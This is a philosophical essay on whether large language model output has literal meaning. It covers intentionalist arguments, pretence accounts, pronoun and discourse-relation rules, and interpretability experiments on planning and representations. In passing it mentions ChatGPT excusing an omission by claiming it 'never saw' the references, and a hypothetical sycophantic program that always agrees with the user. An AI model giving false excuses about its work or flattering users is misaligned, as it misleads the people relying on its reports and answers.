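The thermostat is a better test of Wheeler's argument. Its makers never thought about 70.3 degrees, so it doesn't count against Wheeler that ChatGPT's makers may never have thought about Madrid. But the thermostat's makers did choose a rule that the number on the display stands for the temperature at the sensor, and they built the device to follow it. ChatGPT's makers chose no rule that connects "Madrid" with Madrid. At most, they intended the output to be true when people read it as English, and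 relied on English to determine what each sentence means. That intention can explain why a false answer counts as a malfunction, like a wrong temperature on the display, but it can't explain why the words have their English meanings, because it depends on the words already having those meanings.

Lederman and Mahowald object to the idea that a model's text gets its meaning from its designers. They imagine that Team A builds a language model to measure how probable sentences are, for use in another program, while Team B builds the "same" model as a chatbot. It would be odd, they say, if only Team B's model produced meaningful text.

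Wheeler could reply that purposes sometimes make this kind of difference. If an artist's display of random digits shows "70.3", it isn't misreporting the temperature, even if it looks exactly like his thermostat. This reply is plausible for whether Team A's model *reports* that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but less plausible for whether the sentence is in English, which doesn't seem to depend on what Team A wanted it for.

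Names are another difficulty for him. The bank's "Samuel" refers to one man because a record connects it with the form he filled in. When a chatbot prints "Muhammad is a doctor" with no earlier context, no such record connects the name with anyone, and its designers' general wish for true answers doesn't determine which Muhammad the name refers to.

### Meaning supplied by readers

In their 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever suggested that a machine's output can have meaning because of what an interpreter could learn from it. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising way to explain "Marion Starlight" without giving the machine a mind, but they object that it counts too many things as meaningful. Suppose a frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and its croak sounded like "rain". English speakers could learn about the next day's weather from the frog, but its croak wouldn't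 have linguistic meaning.

Other philosophers think the output has no meaning and readers merely treat it as if it did. In *Meaning by Courtesy*, Ostertag (2023) replied to researchers who had trained language models on the papers of a few academics and claimed that such models could help generate ideas. He argued that readers supply any coherence or novelty they find in the results, because nobody with communicative intentions produced them. Readers normally assume that an author writes in good faith and that what she says will be coherent. If they extend this courtesy to a machine, they may overlook falsehoods and inconsistencies.

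This is sensible advice, but it is awkward for someone who thinks the text is meaningless, since meaningless text can't be false or contradict itself. Ostertag would have to attribute the falsehoods to the reader's interpretation.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning a reader supplies "ersatz meaning". Suppose an ant's trail happens to spell "A bat is stuck in the window". A woman who finds it will automatically think of either the animal or the piece of sports equipment. She is in effect pretending that a competent English speaker wrote the sentence, though she will readily agree when asked that the trail means nothing.

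Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people do the same with chatbots. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot prints that a bat is a mammal and can fly. In their view, nothing makes this "bat" stand for the animal. The user reads it that way because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. If she took it to be about sports equipment, she wouldn't strictly have misunderstood it, but she would have chosen a reading unlikely to teach her anything.

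Mallory's fictionalism is a similar view. He holds that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but meaningful within a game of make-believe. Such games can be informative. In an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, someone explains that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. Italy isn't a boot, but a listener who plays along learns where Crotone is.

### Learning truths from text that says nothing

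If chatbots assert nothing, their users don't learn from them by testimony, that is, by being told things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this and leave open what kind of knowledge users gain instead. An online essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, reaches the same conclusion from the premise that readers care mainly about the thoughts behind a text. That premise is true of a love letter, but someone who asks when the next train leaves mostly wants to know the departure time.

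Pretence alone can't explain how people learn from chatbots. The woman on the beach could play the same game with every ant's trail she found, but she would learn about bats only by luck. Walton's remark about Crotone is informative because Italy is shaped like a boot and the speaker knows where the town is. A chatbot is informative only if it tends to print strings that are true when people read them as English. Language models often do so because many of the people who wrote the training text knew what they were talking about, and because developers trained the models to give answers that people had judged accurate. The pretence gives the user a way to read the string, and the machine's history explains why that reading tends to produce true beliefs. Mallory similarly connects chatbots with scientific instruments, which we can learn from even though they have nothing in mind.

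This explanation is coherent, but it relies mostly on the standing meanings of English words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest that, other things being equal, we should choose the interpretation from which we can expect to learn most. Suppose a chatbot prints "Sydney is the capital of Australia". A reader who took "capital" to mean the largest city would gain a true belief and avoid a false one, but we would say that the chatbot had got it wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the reader is pretending to hear from a competent English speaker, who wouldn't use "capital" that way. In that case they agree with their opponents about how to read the string, and disagree only about whether it really has the meaning the reader gives it.

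Users also react differently from the woman on the beach, who gives up her interpretation as soon as someone asks whether the trail really means anything. Many people who know how chatbots work, including engineers who build them, go on calling the answers true or false. If they sincerely deny that they are pretending, it is hard to see how their pretence differs from an ordinary belief, which may be mistaken.

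Stone and Stojnić add that if we call the meaning of chatbot text an illusion, we may have to say the same about some human messages. A doctor means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" and sends it to a nurse by mistake. She tests a patient at four and can fairly say that she followed his instructions. It would be bizarre to tell her that the message only seemed to mean something. But the doctor wrote the sentence and intended its words to have their English meanings. The example shows that the nurse can rely on his words without knowing what he had in mind, but it doesn't show that words can have meaning when nobody intended anything by them.

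A case without such a writer is harder for the pretence account. Suppose a railway company replaces the program behind its station signs with a chatbot that receives the same data. The old program displays "The 10.15 is delayed" on Monday, the chatbot displays the same sentence on Tuesday, and the train is late both days. According to the pretence account, Monday's sign reported the delay, while Tuesday's passengers only pretended that theirs did, although they learned the same thing in the same way. One could answer that Tuesday's sign is also a report because the company decided to display the chatbot's output, but that would mean people can give a chatbot's words meaning without choosing any of them.

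## The argument that chatbot output is meaningless

Anyone who says that readers only pretend a chatbot's words mean something needs a reason to think that the words mean nothing. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* offers a short argument:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had certain intentions.
2. Language models can't plausibly have those intentions.
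3. Therefore, what they print has no literal meaning.

If human speech doesn't need such intentions, the argument fails even if language models have none, so it makes sense to test the first premise first. "Literal meaning" covers both the standing meaning of the words and the claim a sentence expresses on a particular occasion. A case showing that intentions matter for one may show nothing about the other.

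### Sita and the bat

Most of the support comes from ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita sees a dark shape in a window, mistakes it for an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The shape is actually a cricket bat. Her listeners can see this, so they think she has said something true about the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her "bat" meant the animal because she meant the animal, even though her listeners had no good reason to interpret it that way.

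This verdict seems right. If someone offered to pull the bat out and Sita warned him that it might bite, he would realise he had misunderstood her. But the case shows only that an intention can overrule the circumstances, not that the circumstances settle nothing when there is no intention. Similarly, a woman's will can override the law's default rules about who inherits her house, but if she dies without a will, those rules decide who gets it. To show that a sentence with no intention behind it is meaningless, one would have to show that language has no such default rules.

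In another version, Sita can't tell which kind of bat is in the window, though she is sure it is one or the other. It would be very strange for her to say flatly that a bat is stuck there, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that she must have one kind in mind to make the assertion properly. A simpler explanation is that she would be asserting something she didn't know, whichever way her listeners took the sentence. She doesn't know that an animal is stuck in the window or that a piece of sports equipment is.

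Sita might also overhear the sentence without seeing the window, and later report, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her report is about whichever kind of bat the first speaker meant, even if she doesn't know which. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people rarely use ambiguous words this way. But the case matters for chatbots because someone else's intention settles what her word means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that Sita is deferring to the first speaker, and that deferring itself requires an intention.

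Other sentences leave different things open. "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" doesn't specify whether Frank used the briefcase or the boy was carrying it. Pronouns raise the same problem, as in this example:

> Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses.

Most readers will assume that Maya was wearing her own glasses. If they know that Sita can only make out distant things with her red glasses on, they will take the second sentence to be about Sita. With other background information, Maya could be wearing Sita's glasses, or Sita could be wearing Maya's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention could determine which of these four readings is correct. On this view, if a language model without intentions printed the sentences, there would be no fact about which reading is correct.

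They write that the content of "Malik is quite tall" is indeterminate when a model produces it, but they make an exception in passing for cases where the model is "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt. If a user asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old, for example, the question supplies the comparison. This could be a large exception, since most chatbot output is a reply to a prompt. The ambiguous sentences therefore can't show by themselves that all chatbot output is meaningless.

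### From some sentences to all

Hattiangadi and Schoubye anticipate this objection and give a more general argument. Marks and sounds have endless possible interpretations, as Lewis's account of languages implies, and a community uses one of them only by arbitrary convention. "Awful" and "bully" have changed meaning, and "boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean the luggage space of a car in Britain. People can communicate only if they settle on the same interpretation, so a speaker's attitudes must connect her words with one set of conventions. When Sita says "There is something in the boot", her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. On this argument, words need such attitudes even to have a standing meaning.

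But an intention isn't enough. Among Canadians in Toronto, Sita can't use the sentence to say something about a car, because she has no reason to think they will understand her. She also needs some beliefs about what her words mean in the language and how other people, or her future self, will interpret them.

But suppose she says it in Toronto anyway, with the car in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye remark that her sentence might come across as misleading, or even as a lie. To lie, she would have to say something, and the only thing she could have said is that there is something in some footwear, which she never intended to say. So the local convention seems to have given her sentence its meaning despite her intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that she only appears to have lied and has said nothing. But if her host shakes out his boots to look for a spider, he doesn't seem to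 have misread the English sentence, even though he has misunderstood Sita.

The step from "boot" to all words has another problem. People speak both British and Canadian English, so it makes sense to ask which of them Sita is speaking. But nobody speaks a language in which "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means that snow is white. Somebody could, which is why a community needs conventions. It doesn't follow that whenever someone uses the sentence, something in her mind has to rule out languages that nobody speaks.

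If it did follow, the same difficulty would arise for Sita's thoughts. They depend on patterns of brain activity, which are also physical, and one could match those patterns with the world in endless ways. Something other than a further interpretation must make her thought about animals instead of sports equipment. Perhaps it is her past contact with bats, or thoughts have original intentionality, which printed words lack. Either may be correct, but each goes beyond the observation that physical things have endless possible interpretations. That observation applies to brains as much as to print, so it can't show that only a mind could settle what the print means.

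### Implicit attitudes

If speakers need beliefs about what their words mean and how others will interpret them, small children may not meet the requirement. Critics raised a similar objection to Grice. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a child can use many words competently without having the concept of a convention or of meaning, but they answer that the required attitudes can be implicit.

Explicit attitudes are made up of concepts, and people can put them into words. Someone who explicitly intends to communicate something therefore needs the concept of communication. Implicit attitudes store information in a different form. They show up in behaviour, though people may be unable to put them into words. Psychologists have found that people can keep many abilities when their explicit memory and learning are impaired, which is evidence that implicit attitudes exist.

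Sita knows both words spelled "bat", so she has a concept corresponding to each, one of the animal and one of the equipment. Her implicit beliefs about what the words mean consist in this correspondence and in how the concepts reflect what each word contributes to the truth of a sentence. Her implicit intention is a connection between a thought and what she does. If a belief containing her animal concept leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", she intends to communicate something about an animal, even if she hasn't planned anything.

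This answers the complaint about children well. A toddler who says "juice" because she wants juice can have such an intention without thinking about her father's thoughts. But this kind of intention keeps little of Grice's communicative intention, which required thoughts about the listener's thoughts. If a thought only has to explain the words, a man who mutters about a bat because he is dreaming of one may qualify too. The first premise is now a claim about what kind of internal state produced the words. Someone who explains words by the process that produces them could accept much of this claim without calling the state an intention.

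The definition also gives an awkward result for slips of the tongue. When a woman says "Eleanor" but means Harriett, her thought about Harriett explains why she spoke, so she implicitly intends to talk about Harriett. Yet she says Eleanor's name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that convention limits what she can do with the name, as they already say about Humpty Dumpty, who claims in Lewis Carroll's story that his words mean whatever he chooses. But then "Eleanor" has its usual meaning even though she didn't intend it.

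Some philosophers sympathetic to intentionalism think it has to be weakened on this point. In *Intentionalism out of control*, Pavese and Radulescu describe cases in which a speaker refers to something without intending to, or without knowing how to. They conclude that the mental states that fix reference aren't always intentions. If they are right, the first premise should require some suitable mental state instead of an intention. A machine with no mental states would still fail to meet that requirement, but it would be harder to say exactly what a chatbot lacks.

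### Rules for pronouns

Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise altogether, and pronouns are a hard test for their view. The standing meaning of "she" allows it to stand for any female, so most philosophers think that the speaker's intention must pick one out. LePore, Stojnić and Stone claimed in *Discourse and logical form* (2017) that nothing outside language ever settles what a pronoun stands for, even in part. They compared "he" with "I", which by convention stands for the speaker, even if the speaker believes that he is Napoleon.

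On this account, a conversation has a ranking of people and things by prominence, and "she" refers to the highest-ranked female other than the speaker and the person addressed. The ranking changes word by word. Mentioning someone can move her up, and so can pointing at her, because Stone and Stojnić count pointing gestures as part of language.

In one of their examples, a doctor wants his patient Mary to get her medication at six. He checks his watch, which shows four, points at Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. If the nurse gives Jane the medication at seven, she can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. The example shows that a sentence can say something other than what the speaker mainly had in mind. It shows less clearly that his intentions play no role, since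 he also intended to talk about the patient he was pointing at, who is Jane.

The ranking also depends on how sentences fit together. Suppose you read "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there." You will take the second sentence to explain the first. If the second sentence is "He likes spinach", you will look for an explanation and not find one. Linguists call such connections discourse relations or coherence relations. Stone and Stojnić think that these relations are part of the linguistic structure of a text, and that they affect pronouns according to rules. They illustrate this with "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", which has two readings:

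- If the relation is Result, Liz poked someone because of what Phil did. This relation makes the subject of the first clause most prominent. The subject is Phil, so Liz poked Phil.
- If the relation is Parallel, the sentence compares two similar actions. The pronoun then stands for whoever has the same grammatical position in the first clause. "Him" is the object of "poked" and "Stanley" is the object of "tickled", so Liz poked Stanley.

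An intentionalist can explain this pattern without any rules. Someone who wants to compare what two people did to Stanley will naturally use "him" for Stanley. Someone who wants to describe how Liz took revenge for the tickling will use it for Phil. Stone and Stojnić find this explanation tempting but reject it because of a sentence that the linguist Andrew Kehler published in 2002:

> Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her.

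Kehler reported that people found this sentence odd and thought the speaker had mistakenly used "her" for Reagan. The rule for Parallel predicts this, because "Ronald Reagan" is the object of "admires". If listeners just worked out what the speaker most likely meant, they should have no difficulty, since Thatcher is female, the speaker has just mentioned her, and it makes sense that Bush would worship her. According to Stone and Stojnić, the sentence still sounds like a mistake about Reagan even if the speaker immediately explains that she meant Thatcher.

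Pagin (2023), in *Linguistic Conventions or Open-Ended Reasoning*, suggests that the oddness comes largely from stress. "Absolutely" leads people to stress "worships" and leave "her" unstressed. The unstressed pronoun makes them look for a similarity with the earlier phrase, so they expect "her" to stand for Reagan. Pagin thinks the sentence is much better without "absolutely", although Stojnić denied this when Pagin presented the paper. Both sides agree that the sentence is fine if the speaker stresses "her", but Stone and Stojnić say the relation is then no longer Parallel. Pagin puts the stressed version after "Conservative leaders tend to like conservative leaders." Both clauses then give examples of the same tendency, and he argues that they are still parallel.

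Pagin's explanation weakens the case for a rule about Parallel, but it doesn't obviously support intentionalism. If an unstressed "her" sounds like a mistake about Reagan even to people who know the speaker meant Thatcher, then something about English is still interfering with the speaker's intention.

*Intentionalism and the Natural Interpretation of Discourses* (Radulescu 2023) gives intentionalists a better reply. Radulescu argues that in cases like these, either the audience's reaction isn't about reference or the natural interpretation is wrong. On the first option, Kehler's informants were reacting to how badly the speaker had put the point, and "her" still referred to Thatcher. On the second, they were wrong about whom it referred to. Radulescu points out that Stojnić already accepts that listeners can make such mistakes about words, because she holds that the word they naturally hear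 may not be the one the speaker uttered. But if natural reactions are unreliable evidence about reference, this also weakens the case of Sita's bat, which relies on what most people would say about it.

Devitt (2023) objects more generally, in *Incoherent Meanings*, that we should explain thoughts and speaker meaning before sentence meaning, because we are interested in language because people use it to communicate their thoughts. One could accept this order for a language as a whole but still think that its rules, once they exist, determine what a particular pronoun stands for.

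### What selects the discourse relation?

If the rules are as Stone and Stojnić describe, they determine who "him" refers to only once something has settled whether the relation is Result or Parallel. The words "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" are compatible with both. Stone and Stojnić answer that the sentence is ambiguous between two linguistic forms, each of which determines what the pronoun refers to. In her book *Context and Coherence* (2021), which Pagin quotes at length, Stojnić allows that general reasoning can help a listener recognise which form he has heard, just as it can help him recognise which word "bank" is. She calls this step "pre-semantic" because the listener has to identify the form before he can interpret it.

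Harris, reviewing the book in *Una Stojnić, Context and Coherence*, thinks this just relabels the problem, because choosing between possible forms takes the same knowledge of people and situations as choosing between possible referents. He imagines two friends who witness a horrific car accident. Several hours later, after they have talked about other things, one notices that the other looks disturbed and asks, "Are you still thinking about that?" The accident is no longer in view and nothing they have said makes it prominent, so it is hard to see which rule of grammar could select it as the referent of "that."

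Pagin argues that a listener can't settle the discourse relation before working out whom the pronoun refers to. Discourse relations hold between complete claims, and "Liz poked him" isn't a complete claim until "him" refers to someone. The listener therefore has to compare two combinations, Result with Phil and Parallel with Stanley, and choose the one that makes more sense. Stojnić agrees that the listener may consider how plausible each reading is, but maintains that once the listener has settled the relation, grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to. Pagin suspects that the two views predict the same interpretations.

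This disagreement is mostly about how listeners work out what a speaker has said. For chatbots, the more important question is what gives the text on the screen one form rather than the other. With a human speaker, the obvious answer is that she meant, for instance, that Liz was getting back at Phil. *Intentions and Information in Discourse* describes how a listener can infer what an author is trying to do and use that to narrow down the relations that could connect the sentences. One of its examples is "George Bush is a weak-willed president. He's sure to veto House Bill 1711." The listener expects the first sentence to give a cause of the veto or evidence for it. A weak will is neither, so the two sentences don't fit together. If the author's intentions also *determine* the relation, then Stone and Stojnić explain pronouns without intentions but still need intentions to explain discourse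 relations.

They could say that the relation depends on the process that produced the sentence, as they already say about words. Something inside the chatbot would then have to differ depending on whether it printed the sentence as a story of revenge or as a comparison. Such a difference is plausible if the chatbot is continuing a story in which Liz has sworn to get even with Phil. But if a user has only asked for an example of a sentence with a pronoun, there may be no such difference, and then nothing seems to determine whom Liz poked.

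### What a conversation can settle

The hardest cases for discourse rules involve knowledge that people share but haven't mentioned. In one of Pagin's examples, someone asks "How was the conference?" and another person answers "She did it again." Both know who "she" is. A chatbot can't rely on such memories. Whatever it shares with a particular user has to reach it as input, such as earlier messages, pictures or saved notes. An account on which the preceding discourse settles what pronouns refer to may therefore be more plausible for chatbots than for people.

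Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Sita can only see distant things through her red glasses, and asks for two sentences explaining how she spotted Maya. The chatbot prints "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." The user asked for an explanation, and the second sentence explains the first only if "she" is Sita. If the user had asked what Maya looked like, "she" would have been Maya. The request determines how the sentences fit together, and therefore who "she" is.

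An intentionalist may reply that the request can determine what "she" means in the answer only because the user intended something by the request. This may be true, but the first premise requires an intention in whoever produced the words, and the user didn't produce the answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a prompt can determine what "tall" means in an answer, so they would need a reason why it can't do the same for "she".

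A friend could answer the user's request with the same two sentences and perversely mean that Maya was the one wearing glasses. The friend's intention might then determine what the sentences meant, despite the request, as Sita's intention did despite the circumstances when she spoke about the bat. A chatbot without intentions has nothing to override the request, so the request determines the meaning, just as the law's default rules determine who inherits when someone dies without a will.

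Sometimes the conversation doesn't settle the reading either. If the user asks for any two sentences about two women, nothing determines who is wearing whose glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the output would strictly speaking be meaningless. This is too strong, because a sentence that makes no single definite claim can still exclude some possibilities, and meaningless marks can't. On all four readings, one of the women was wearing red glasses. If a photograph shows that neither was wearing any, a reader can say the second sentence is wrong without deciding whom it is about. Likewise, "A bat is stuck in the window" is false of an empty window whichever kind of bat it is about.

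Chatbots could also avoid many of these gaps by using fewer pronouns. After failing to mention the references to Madonna and Instagram in Amanda Guinzburg's essays, ChatGPT printed the excuse that it "never saw them". Stone and Stojnić imagine a version that repeats the phrase "specific references like Madonna or Instagram" in place of "them". They think this would only make the reply wordier and slightly more confusing. It would be surprising if the change also made a meaningless clause meaningful.

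Hattiangadi and Schoubye can object that the sentences about the glasses have just four readings only if the marks are English words with their usual meanings. Their general argument is supposed to show that whether the marks are such words also depends on the attitudes of whoever produced them. When a chatbot answers a question about Spain with "Madrid is the capital of Spain", that argument is also their only basis for calling the sentence meaningless, because the sentence contains no pronoun or word like "tall" whose interpretation depends on an intention.

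## Whether language models have intentions

Even if words need an intention behind them to be meaningful, chatbot output is meaningless only if chatbots lack the right intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the claim that chatbots lack these intentions by describing how language models work, so one can check that claim against experiments on the models.

In such experiments, researchers could find states that guide a model's output without showing that those states are about anything. They could also find states that are about something without finding any intention to communicate it. The pins on a music box's cylinder guide what it plays, but they aren't about anything. A woman's belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain is about Madrid, whether or not she ever mentions it. If she intends to tell a friend, her intention is also about the friend.

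### One vector for two kinds of bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye first argue that because both senses of "bat" share one input vector, a state involving that vector couldn't determine which kind of bat a model's sentence was about.

The input vector for "bat" is the same whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment, but it is only the start of a language model's calculation. If a user asks for French translations of two sentences, one using each sense, a chatbot will normally write "chauve-souris" for the animal and "batte" for the equipment. The difference must come from what the model computes from the surrounding text, which fits the evidence that contextual embeddings separate word senses.

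Later layers also put the pieces of words back together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a stand-in for parts of the model out of "features", units of activity that people can often interpret, and tested their findings by strengthening or weakening those features in the original model. When they asked the model in French for the opposite ("contraire") of "small", it received "contraire" in several pieces, but features in later layers responded to the meaning of the whole word.

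The same prompt in English, French and Chinese activated many of the same features. When the researchers replaced the features for size with features for heat taken from an English prompt, the model printed the opposite of "hot" in whichever language it was prompted in. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found something similar in the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it printed the Chinese for "big". When they replaced internal states associated with the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", it printed the Chinese for "long". These states guide the output and aren't tied to one spelling or language.

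Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model can't tell whether its vectors encode language, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, because the same kind of network can learn from any of them. But that describes the network before training. A nerve cell works in much the same way whether its signals started in an eye or an ear, and people can tell sights from sounds.

Gurnee and colleagues have more direct evidence, from a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each text unit in the model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of internal activity that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to print that unit now or later. The researchers can look for these patterns while the model is printing something else, and swap one for another. They gave the model a Spanish passage that never named its language, and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".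 The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. So a trained model has a state that distinguishes one language from another and affects its answers, although some of its handling of Spanish doesn't depend on that state.

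### Steps that never reach the screen

Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a chatbot with Sita, who is asked how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. She thinks of the two places, remembers that the F train stops near the university, and says so because she wants to answer. They say a language model has no memories about Jackson Heights, only stored information about which text units tend to follow "Ja", "ck" and "son".

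Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered a similar question. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model printed "Austin". Features for Texas were active as it produced this answer, though neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned Texas. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model printed "Sacramento". They also found evidence of a simpler, direct association between Dallas and Austin, so the model seems to have combined this with reasoning through Texas.

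In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers tested whether the pattern for "spider" just has some of the answer "8" mixed into it. They compared replacing the unstated step with replacing the answer directly. Replacing the unstated step took effect in earlier layers, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

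They also tested the same swap on several questions. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

These states clearly guide output, and the case that they have content is good but incomplete. The lens finds a state by its effect on which words the model prints, so the state for "China" could be about the word rather than the country. But activating it in place of the state for "France" leads to "Beijing" and "Asia" as well as "China". On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the state is about China only if training preserved it because it carries information about China, and exchanging states doesn't test that.

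On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition, someone has an implicit intention as soon as a thought explains her words, so it matters a great deal for them whether a model's states have content. If the states do, the experiments have already shown how they help explain what the model prints. To keep their premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye must deny that the states have content or insist that Sita has something more. Their appeal to endless possible interpretations doesn't help, since it applies to brains too.

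Their better reply is that "China" isn't a claim. Sita's intention involves a complete thought, that a bat is stuck in the window, but the experiments mostly swap one element of an answer at a time. A model could have states about China and capitals without having any state that amounts to wanting to say that Beijing is the capital of China.

### Prediction and chance

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that because developers train language models from start to finish to predict text units, any beliefs the models have must be about statistical correlations between those units, and any intentions they have are to predict the next one.

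This argument assumes that the states of a trained system must be about whatever its training rewarded. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but a man looking for his keys isn't trying to have children, and his belief about where the keys are isn't about having children. The argument also describes training incompletely, because a reward model can give a high score to an answer that appears in no dataset.

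Random sampling is a more interesting difference from human speakers because it can change which claim a chatbot makes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye report that models work best at temperatures of about 0.7 or 0.8, so some randomness is normal.

How much the random draw matters depends on the scores. If "Madrid" scores seven points higher than "Barcelona", it is about 1,100 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at 0.7, so the model will give the same answer almost every time. If the scores are close, the draw may determine which claim appears, and it is hard to believe that the model intended to make that claim beforehand.

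An element of chance doesn't rule out an intention. A man who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants intends to go to the one that wins. Developers can also switch the randomness off by having the model always pick the unit with the highest score. Hattiangadi and Schoubye presumably wouldn't say that this gives a chatbot intentions, so randomness can't be their main reason for denying that it has them.

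### Reward and commitment

Stone and Stojnić give a different reason, drawn from Michael Bratman's work. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argued that an intention involves a commitment, which makes it more than a strong desire. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to visit her sister on Friday. She stops weighing whether to go, turns down invitations for Friday, and starts looking at trains. She can reconsider if something important changes, but otherwise the matter is settled. People have limited time to think, so settling things this way is useful, even if they sometimes miss a better option.

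Training with a reward model makes a chatbot more likely to produce text that scores highly, but Stone and Stojnić doubt that this involves committing to any particular outcome. They imagine a sycophantic program and a user who asks, "Which is right: P or Q? I think it's P." The program prints "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, so it favours the word "Yes" whichever claim follows.

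Maximising a reward is different from making a commitment, but a finished chatbot normally produces its answers without consulting the reward model, which is used during training. Training may have produced something like plans because plans helped to get good scores. Similarly, a child praised for keeping promises may come to keep them without thinking about praise. Finding out whether a chatbot makes commitments therefore requires examining the finished network as well as what its developers rewarded.

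### Choosing the rhyme before the line

The best-known evidence of planning comes from rhyming couplets. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

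The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The features for "rabbit" helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They could also make it end the line with an unrelated word, "green", but only by intervening at the line break.

They then activated "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In another poem, activating "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which ends with a similar animal instead of the chosen word.

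Gurnee and colleagues report a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model followed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the new plan had also changed the word before the rhyme.

This resembles part of Bratman's account of intention, since the model settles on an end early and then finds words that lead to it. Chance doesn't explain the rabbit line, because the researchers had the model choose the most likely token at every step. But they didn't test whether the plan would survive an obstacle, such as an awkward word introduced mid-line by random sampling. A writer committed to "rabbit" would look for another way to reach it, while a less committed one might drop it.

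It is also unclear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some. They got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from the successes. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning in other language models similar to what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku.

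*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* is more cautious. It counts something as planning only if a single state helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as when a state for "accountant" makes them print "an" instead of "a" beforehand. With couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large models rarely planned far ahead.

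The rhyme experiments provide better evidence for the kind of intention Kaplan required than for the kind Grice required. Kaplan thought a speaker must intend to use a particular word, and a state that leads a model to end its line with "rabbit" could be such an intention. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the state is also about the person who asked for the poem, as Grice's account would require.

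A homonym would be a harder test of Kaplan's requirement. If a model planned to end a line with "bat", its state at the line break might be specific to the animal or to the equipment, in which case swapping one state for the other should change the words leading up to "bat". If the state concerned only sound and spelling, the plan wouldn't determine which of the two words the model was going to print.

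### Recognising what someone wants

A speaker with a communicative intention has to think about her audience. In the July preprint *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) looked for something related in language models, a representation of what a user hopes to get by sending a message. Each message ended by presenting something the sender had made, such as a birdhouse that now worked. An earlier sentence indicated whether the sender wanted appreciation or criticism.

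Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the two using the model's internal state just before it replied. The training used seven pairs of phrasings, and the test used an eighth. The probe was right every time on all six models, which had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, while a classifier that used only the words in the messages did no better than chance. The probe was also 99 per cent accurate on two models that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, so learning to predict text seems to be enough to produce the state it detected.

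The replies were much less reliable. One of the smallest models, Qwen-3B, respected a wish for appreciation only 65 per cent of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. When Kwon added a related pattern to the model's internal activity, the rate rose to 98 per cent. The pattern that worked came from a later layer than the one where the probe did best, so the experiment doesn't show that the state the probe detected produced the replies.

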